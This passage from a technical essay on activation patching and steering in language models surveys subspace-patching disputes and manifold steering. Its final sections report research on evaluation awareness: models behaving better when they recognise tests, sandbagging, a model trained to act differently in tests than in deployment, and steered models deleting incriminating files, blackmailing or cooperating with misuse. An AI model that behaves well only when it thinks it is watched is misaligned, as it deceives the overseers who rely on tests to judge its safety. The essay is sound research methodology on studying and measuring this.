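The circuit picks the class with the highest value, breaking ties in favor of the earlier letter. After the patch in case 1, $u_3$ is 0.5, so $y_A$ and $y_B$ are both 0.25 and $y_C$ is $k - 0.5$. The circuit answers A when $k$ is at most 0.75 and C when it is higher. On natural activations, it can answer C only if $k$ exceeds 1.25. The paper uses a more cautious limit of 1. An experimenter who tested the patch only with $k = 0$ would see the expected answer and no sign that the patch had also made the circuit more likely to answer C.

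Researchers can't test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing the intervention in several contexts. Their procedure for classifying divergence projects a patched activation onto a flat approximation of the nearby natural activations, then adds the difference $v$ between the patched activation and its projection to a range of natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, $v$ counts as harmless.

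They warn that this is only approximate, and their own circuit shows how it can go wrong. The difference $v$ is $(0, 0, 0, -0.5)$ in case 1 and $(0, 0, 0, 0.5)$ in case 2. If we compare only the circuit's choice between A and B, adding $v$ to the four natural activations never changes the choice in case 1, but in case 2 it changes one choice from B to A. The procedure would therefore classify case 1, the hidden pathway, as harmless and case 2 as harmful. If we instead compare scores with a strict tolerance, it classifies both as harmful.

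*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, turns the distinction into an automatic check. It fits a mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to natural activations and flags a patched activation $a$ if

$$\sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)} > 2.$$

A flagged activation counts as pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the effect the researcher is trying to explain, and as harmless otherwise. Both thresholds are questionable. The average squared distance of natural activations equals their number of dimensions, so unless the distance is rescaled, a limit of 2 would also flag almost all natural activations with hundreds of dimensions. The 10% threshold is questionable because a large effect may come from the network's normal mechanism, and a small effect may be dormant.

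### The dispute over subspaces

Researchers had already argued about hidden pathways in connection with subspace patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input $x$ through three units:

$$h := (x, 0, x), \qquad y := 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and $h_2$ would affect the output if it varied, but it never does. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, because the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs now changes $h_2$ as well. The output is 5, just as if we had patched $h_3$, which normally carries the number. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because we seem to have found a variable in the network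 when the patch created it.

They looked for the same thing in GPT-2-small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. With alignment search, they trained a single direction to carry the information about which name comes first, once in an MLP layer and once in the running total of the components' outputs. An MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately, and earlier work had found this one unimportant for the task. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original preference.

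| What they patched | MLP layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that affects later components | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, patching the learned direction had a sizeable effect, but most of it disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, or when they patched the whole activation instead. In the running total, the effect survived both changes, though there they approximated the part of the direction that matters by what three important attention heads can read.

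In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers behind alignment search reject the word "illusion". They argue that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part also rules out directions that Makelov and colleagues accept. In the copying network, the part of the $h_3$ direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

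By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If we rescale each part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, both directions keep their full effect. (The arithmetic gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger.) With or without rescaling, the test doesn't single out the illusory direction in this network.

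Distance from the natural activations doesn't identify the illusory patch either. The natural activations all have the form $(x, 0, x)$. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which is $\sqrt{8}$ from the nearest natural activation, while the illusory patch gives $(3, 2, 1)$, which is only $\sqrt{6}$ away. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this example are artificial, because a rotation of the three units swaps the two directions.

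The case for an illusion therefore depends on the experiments with real models. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in GPT-2 but interpret it differently. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the percentage in the table can approach 50% when a probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift still matters because several components often carry the same signal, and three shifts of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training and testing a direction on the same single pair of facts.

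That criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, because Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates. They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This second result is the best evidence for their interpretation, just as perfect alignments with untrained models counted against flexible maps.

Later work has moved the question from whether these directions are illusions to how large an effect should count as evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. To a first approximation, the whole patch changes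 the output by $w \cdot \Delta$, and a patch along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

The effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, the whole patch has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of $\tfrac12$. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern.

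Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. When they trained alignment search in the usual way, to make the source's answer more probable, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole patch on almost all tasks at the last activation before the output. In one small model judging film reviews, its effect was three times as large. Inside the network, it also had a larger effect at most of the places they tested, including some where the whole patch had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces. This supports the original worry without requiring anyone to label a direction dormant or disconnected, because a larger effect may only reflect a training objective that rewards larger effects.

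Another response is to choose subspaces that vary nearly independently of each other, so that researchers can recombine their values without leaving the natural distribution. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for such subspaces. Their near-independence comes close to meeting the condition in Grant and colleagues' theorem, that every combination of values occurs naturally.

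### Training for natural activations

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence by adding a term to the objective of alignment search. For each patch, they collect natural activations from inputs where the variables have the values that the patch is meant to produce. The average of these is the *counterfactual latent vector*, $h_{CL}$. If $\hat h$ is the patched activation, the added loss is

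$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\,\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

which is lower when the two vectors are close together and point the same way. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence without reducing interchange intervention accuracy.

They then used a version that applies only to the subspaces for the variables of interest. They created artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions, and trained a small network to sort them into ten classes. The table compares alignment search trained only on the network's behaviour with alignment search trained only on the new loss.

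| Trained on | Divergence (earth mover's distance) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The accuracies are almost the same, but the new loss gave better results when Grant and colleagues trained an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence in training was associated with higher accuracy on the new classes. Their regression has a slope of −0.34 and accounts for 73% of the variation in accuracy. That slope predicts a gain of less than one percentage point when divergence falls from 0.032 to 0.007. The runs used three different training objectives, so the choice of objective may have both lowered divergence and raised accuracy, without one causing the other.

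Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for deciding which divergence is harmful to a given claim. Their modified loss reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and they tested it only in simple settings. They also note that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead trains a generative model on natural activations and uses it to keep steered activations realistic.

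Using an average as the target causes a further problem. In the artificial task, each class forms a single cluster, so the average of its activations is a typical member. The ReLU circuit, however, assigns the average of class A, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, to B, so training a patch to approach that average would move it towards the wrong class.

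## Choosing what should change with the target

An average makes a poor target when natural activations lie on a curve, because the average falls inside the curve. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. Their average is the centre, which represents no day. A straight path from Monday to Thursday also crosses the inside of the circle. Its midpoint is 0.22 from the centre, and the path never comes within 0.67 of Tuesday or Wednesday.

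A path around the circle passes through both days. To follow it, we have to change the two coordinates together, even if we only asked for a different day. Several methods from 2026 let related parts of an activation change together.

### Steering around the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried this on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28, near the end of the network. They also recorded the probability it gave to each day and to all other answers combined.

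They then fitted a smooth curve, or *manifold*, to the activations. They reduced each activation to the 64 directions that vary most, averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, and drew a curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the output probabilities in much the same way. For this they took square roots, so that the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

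$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\big\|.$$

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the average activations for the starting day and the final day. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the straight path and the curved path are

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1,$$

$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

Here $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two days along the activation curve, and $s$ maps a position to an activation. For each of 50 points on each path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with the one at that point and ran the later layers.

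On the curved path, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any single concept near the middle. To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues added up their distance from the output curve $\mathcal{M}_y$ along the path:

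$$E = \int_0^1 d\big(\gamma(t), \mathcal{M}_y\big)\,dt, \qquad d(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i},$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is the output distribution at point $t$ and the distance is to the nearest point on the curve. The table gives this score for four tasks. It also gives the correlation between distances in activation space, which they measured along the curve or in a straight line, and distances along the output curve.

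| Task | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line | Unnaturalness, curve | Unnaturalness, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The distance along a curve from A to D is the sum of the steps from A to B, B to C and C to D. If two curves pass through the letters in the same order with fairly even steps, these distances will correlate strongly whatever shape the curves have, and the researchers already knew the order when they fitted the curves. The steering results are also partly unsurprising, because the curved path goes through the average activation for Tuesday, and we would expect inserting that activation to produce "Tuesday".

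A search in the opposite direction is more persuasive. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and looked for activations that would produce it. On a scale where 1 means lying exactly on the activation curve, the paths they found scored 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The scores for age were lower, at 0.47 for the paths they found and 0.24 for a straight line.

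These experiments change the answer the model is about to give. The supposition about Wednesday in "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is" would instead require changing the day from which the model calculates its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues leave such intermediate quantities to future work, along with abstract concepts such as refusal.

The curved path also changes more than the day. The average activation for Wednesday is taken over questions such as "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". When the researchers insert it, they replace details of the original question with an average over several questions, though the supposition is only about the answer.

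### Expecting 500

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case where the unstated change is easy to measure. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number had roughly the right mean and spread. When the standard deviation was fixed at 100 and the mean varied, the activations lay along a curve.

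The researchers then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700, aiming for 500. The predicted mean reached 500 along both a straight path and the curve. The predictions became much more spread out along the straight path, while their standard deviation stayed close to 100 along the curve.

"If the model had expected 500 on average" doesn't specify the spread, which could be filled in at least two ways. If the model put all its probability on a mean of 500, the standard deviation would stay at 100. If it put equal probability on means of 300 and 700, the average would still be 500, but the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{100^2 + 200^2}$, or about 224.

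Widely spread predictions also occur without steering. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the predictions are naturally wide just after the evidence changes and narrow once it has been stable for a long time. The researchers fitted their curve to activations with a standard deviation of 100, so steering along it amounts to supposing that the evidence has been stable. A curve fitted to activations from just after a switch might have given a different spread.

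### Keeping the remainder

A third method changes the part of an activation that fits a curved model of the data and puts the rest back unchanged. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use a mapping $\phi$ from activations to a smaller space, where a straight step corresponds to a curved path in the original space. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the direction of the step and $\alpha$ its size, the new activation is

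$$h^* = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) + \alpha z\big) + \big[h - \phi^{-1}(\phi(h))\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the part of $h$ that the mapping can't reproduce. Keeping it preserves details of the particular prompt. But like subspace patching, it also combines a new value in one part of the activation with an old value in another, and that combination may never occur naturally.

Raval and colleagues compared curved and straight steering for eight traits in two small models. Curved steering had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons and straight steering in 5, with one tie. In Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering raised the probability of choosing a "corrigible" answer, one that accepts human correction, by 93.4 percentage points, while straight steering raised it by only 2.1. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, curved steering raised the rudeness score by 26.1 points out of 100, while straight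 steering raised it by 85.7. These results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. They also measure how strongly each method changes the intended trait, not whether curved steering changes fewer other things.

### Natural states and credit

Letting related features move together has a cost. Suppose that a researcher wants to know the effect of a target $T$, and that another feature $C$ is part of the same activation. The argument goes as follows:

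1. On natural activations, $C$ has a different value whenever $T$ does.
2. So an activation with a new value of $T$ and the old value of $C$ is not natural.
3. So any intervention on $T$ that produces a natural activation changes $C$ too.
4. $C$ also affects the output.
5. So the change in the output could be due to $T$, to $C$ or to both, and we can't credit it to $T$ alone.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let the output be $y := aT + bC$, and let $C = \beta T$ on natural activations. If we raise $T$ by one unit and let $C$ follow, the output changes by

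$$a + b\beta.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the result is 1 if $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, or if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. In the second case, $T$ has no effect on the output. If we change $T$ and hold $C$ fixed, the output changes by $a$, which separates the two cases. But this assumes that the equation still holds for combinations of $T$ and $C$ that no input produces. That assumption can fail, as it did in the two-copy network when only one copy changed.

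$T$ and $C$ are parts of the same layer, which the network computes from earlier layers, so neither causes the other. We therefore can't avoid the problem by counting the change in $C$ as an effect of $T$. Changing them together is more like backtracking to an earlier cause.

The first premise is often too strong. Correlations between features usually have exceptions, so a researcher can take the new value of $T$ from an input that has the old value of $C$. Wurgaft and colleagues give an example where two features vary independently. They assigned words to the cells of a five-by-five grid and showed the model a long random walk between neighbouring cells. From this context alone, the model's activations came to reflect the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the vertical position and had little effect on the horizontal one. Every row occurs with every column,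 so the researchers could keep the activation natural and still attribute the effect to a single feature.

The fourth premise fails when $C$ doesn't affect later layers. In the remaining cases, $T$ and $C$ always vary together and both might matter. Researchers can't tell from ordinary inputs which of the two the network relies on, so I think they should attribute the effect to the pair. They can still change $T$ alone, but the result describes the network in a state it never reaches without intervention.

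### What comes along with a direction

Steering in a straight line has the same problem, because the usual steering vector is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, so it includes everything that differs between the sets.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five steering methods on three model families, using 18 datasets that cover nine aspects of safety. Steering against one problem often made others worse. Scores for social behaviours fell most, by up to 76%. Steering that changed whether models refuse requests often worsened their moral judgement, and steering against false statements shifted their political views in ways that differed between models.

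Side effects like these could occur even if a vector carries only one concept. The refusal vector may also contain something about morality, which would be an unstated co-change. Or it may contain only refusal, and changing refusal affects moral answers in later layers, which would be a genuine effect of the target. To find out which is true, researchers have to divide up the vector or look at what happens in the later layers.

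The online post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used a steering vector made from 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering towards the automated grader made a model behave worse in two test scenarios, about murder and corporate espionage, and slightly better in a third, about blackmail. In a rough attempt to divide this contrast into parts, a reader then made separate vectors for who does the grading and for the grading criterion, and scored the steered model on several personality traits.

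| Steering | Power-seeking | Machiavellianism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 34 | 77 |
| Original vector | 33 | 34 | 62 |
| Evaluator only | 42 | 44 | 68 |
| Criterion only | 13 | 27 | 70 |
| Random vector | 24 | 31 | 78 |

The original vector left Machiavellianism at 34, although one part raised it to 44 and the other lowered it to 27. A researcher who tested only the whole vector would have concluded that grading does not affect this trait. The reader called the replication rushed, and a random vector moved power-seeking by 5 points, so the smaller differences may mean nothing.

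### If the model had not taken the situation for a test

Developers test a model's safety partly by placing it in invented scenarios where it could do something harmful. If the model recognises the test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and want to know what the model would have done without it.

Models do seem to represent the difference between test prompts and real ones. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The classifiers could tell the two apart and identified existing safety tests as tests. Steering also partly exposed *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the distinction was readable in all six open models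 it examined but only partly matched what the models wrote. A model may therefore represent a prompt as a test without mentioning it.

To test whether steering gives the right answer, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, built a model whose behaviour in deployment they already knew. They trained it on documents that described it as adding type hints, a kind of label in Python code, during tests but not in deployment, and strengthened the habit with further training. When they steered against evaluation awareness, the model behaved during tests as it would in deployment. They had taken the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector couldn't simply contain the new link between tests and type hints. This is good evidence that the method can work. But type hints are harmless, and a vector that doesn't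 directly affect their use might still directly affect a model's tendency to cause harm.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used the method on models it was about to release. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes 14 vectors. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered away from each vector at every token.

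| Evaluation | How often the unsteered model mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features. These reduced mentions of a test less than the chosen vectors did and produced no harmful actions on the first evaluation. If the 14 chosen vectors were no different from the controls, the largest of the 24 effects would be among the 14 more than half the time. The maximum of 8–9% is therefore weaker evidence than the fact that several of the chosen vectors, and none of the controls, produced harmful actions. The controls matched the other features in length but not the sentence vectors, whose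 lengths varied, so they are a weaker check on the sentence vectors.

Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It acknowledges that a vector might combine evaluation awareness with good behaviour itself, but considers this less likely because neither the sentences nor the features refer to ethics.

In one of its examples, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered away from a sentence about "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and towards one about "having a conversation with a user", the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made it take whatever actions were available without considering their ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning. The steering may also have introduced the idea of a user,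 since the scenario contained no user, only an automated message.

In 2026, Anthropic repeated the approach on Claude Opus 4.6 with four vectors, all derived from contrasting prompts. The control vectors came from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Anthropic steered at all layers with a strength of 0.1, where 1 equals the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Stronger steering began to produce garbled or odd outputs.

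Only the vector about testing and conversation had more than a small effect. This vector led to fewer mentions of a test and moderately more misbehaviour in automated audits, where another model sets up scenarios and plays the other participants. The increase was mainly in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Harmful actions stayed near zero in separate tests of research sabotage, framing people for crimes, and blackmail.

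The steering also didn't fully remove its target. Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each response to the blackmail test and had another model interpret their activations. Signs of evaluation awareness became less common but remained fairly frequent, even in responses that never mentioned a test. The absolute rates are hard to interpret, because a response counted if any one of its 50 tokens showed a sign of awareness. If the interpreting model had an independent 2% chance of a false positive on each token, 64% of responses with no evaluation awareness would still be counted.

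Unrelated vectors may not be neutral controls. The UK's AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a model with public weights. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, a vector about whether a book was on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector about evaluation. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to say it was in a test and to refrain from blackmail. The institute's researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real effects of evaluation awareness. But if the summary is accurate, researchers need many controls to learn how much an arbitrary vector can change a model's behaviour.

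Steering may itself be a sign to the model that it is being tested. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to detect steering vectors in their own activations. The best model detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. This doesn't show that models can detect steering without such training, but evaluators can't assume that it will go undetected.

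There is also a difference between the question that steering answers and the one that developers care about. Let $c$ be the scenario, $e$ the model's evaluation awareness and $y$ its behaviour, with

$$e := f(c), \qquad y := g(c, e).$$

Steering keeps the invented scenario and lowers $e$ to some value $e'$, so it estimates $g(c, e')$. Developers want to know $g(c', f(c'))$, the behaviour in a real situation $c'$. The first involves an intervention on $e$, while the second requires backtracking to the input. The two can differ because the implausible details of the invented scenario may affect behaviour by a route other than evaluation awareness. They can also differ because awareness in real use may not be low. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise attempts at misuse partly by considering whether it is in a test, and may do the same with real users. In that case, steering removes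 a protection that the model would have had in real use.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness (METR, 2026). Anthropic has continued to steer against evaluation awareness. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes similar experiments on a later model.

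### What to report

Whichever method researchers use, readers can judge the result only if they know what the intervention supposed. A report should state the target, the inserted value, what stayed fixed, what could move, and the claim that this supports. For the audits of Opus 4.6, it could look like this:

| Item | Audits of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Target | The representation of being in a test, with written mentions of a test as the measure |
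| Inserted value | The old activation minus the vector about testing and conversation, at all layers, with a strength of 0.1 |
| Held fixed | The model's weights and the auditor's initial instructions, including anything implausible in them |
| Allowed to move | Everything else that differs between the two sentences, such as the presence of a user; all later computation; the auditor's replies |
| Claim | Subtracting this vector made the model cooperate with misuse more often in these audits, and controls from unrelated sentences had much smaller effects |

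Researchers are most likely to leave out the fourth row, because they may not know everything that a vector changes. They can at least list the rival features they checked, such as suspicion of harmful intent, and report how far each one moved. Any of these features that they held at its original value, as the modeller does when restricting the scope of a backtracking counterfactual, belongs in the third row. If they let the features follow the target along a curve, they should also say which inputs they used to fit the curve.

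The claim in the last row is about a vector. To claim that the model cooperated with misuse *because* it no longer took the situation for a test, researchers would need similar results from several differently worded vectors, a large set of controls, and evidence that the model could still recognise harmful requests as well as before. To claim that the model would behave this way in real use, they would also need scenarios realistic enough that the unsteered model doesn't take them for tests.
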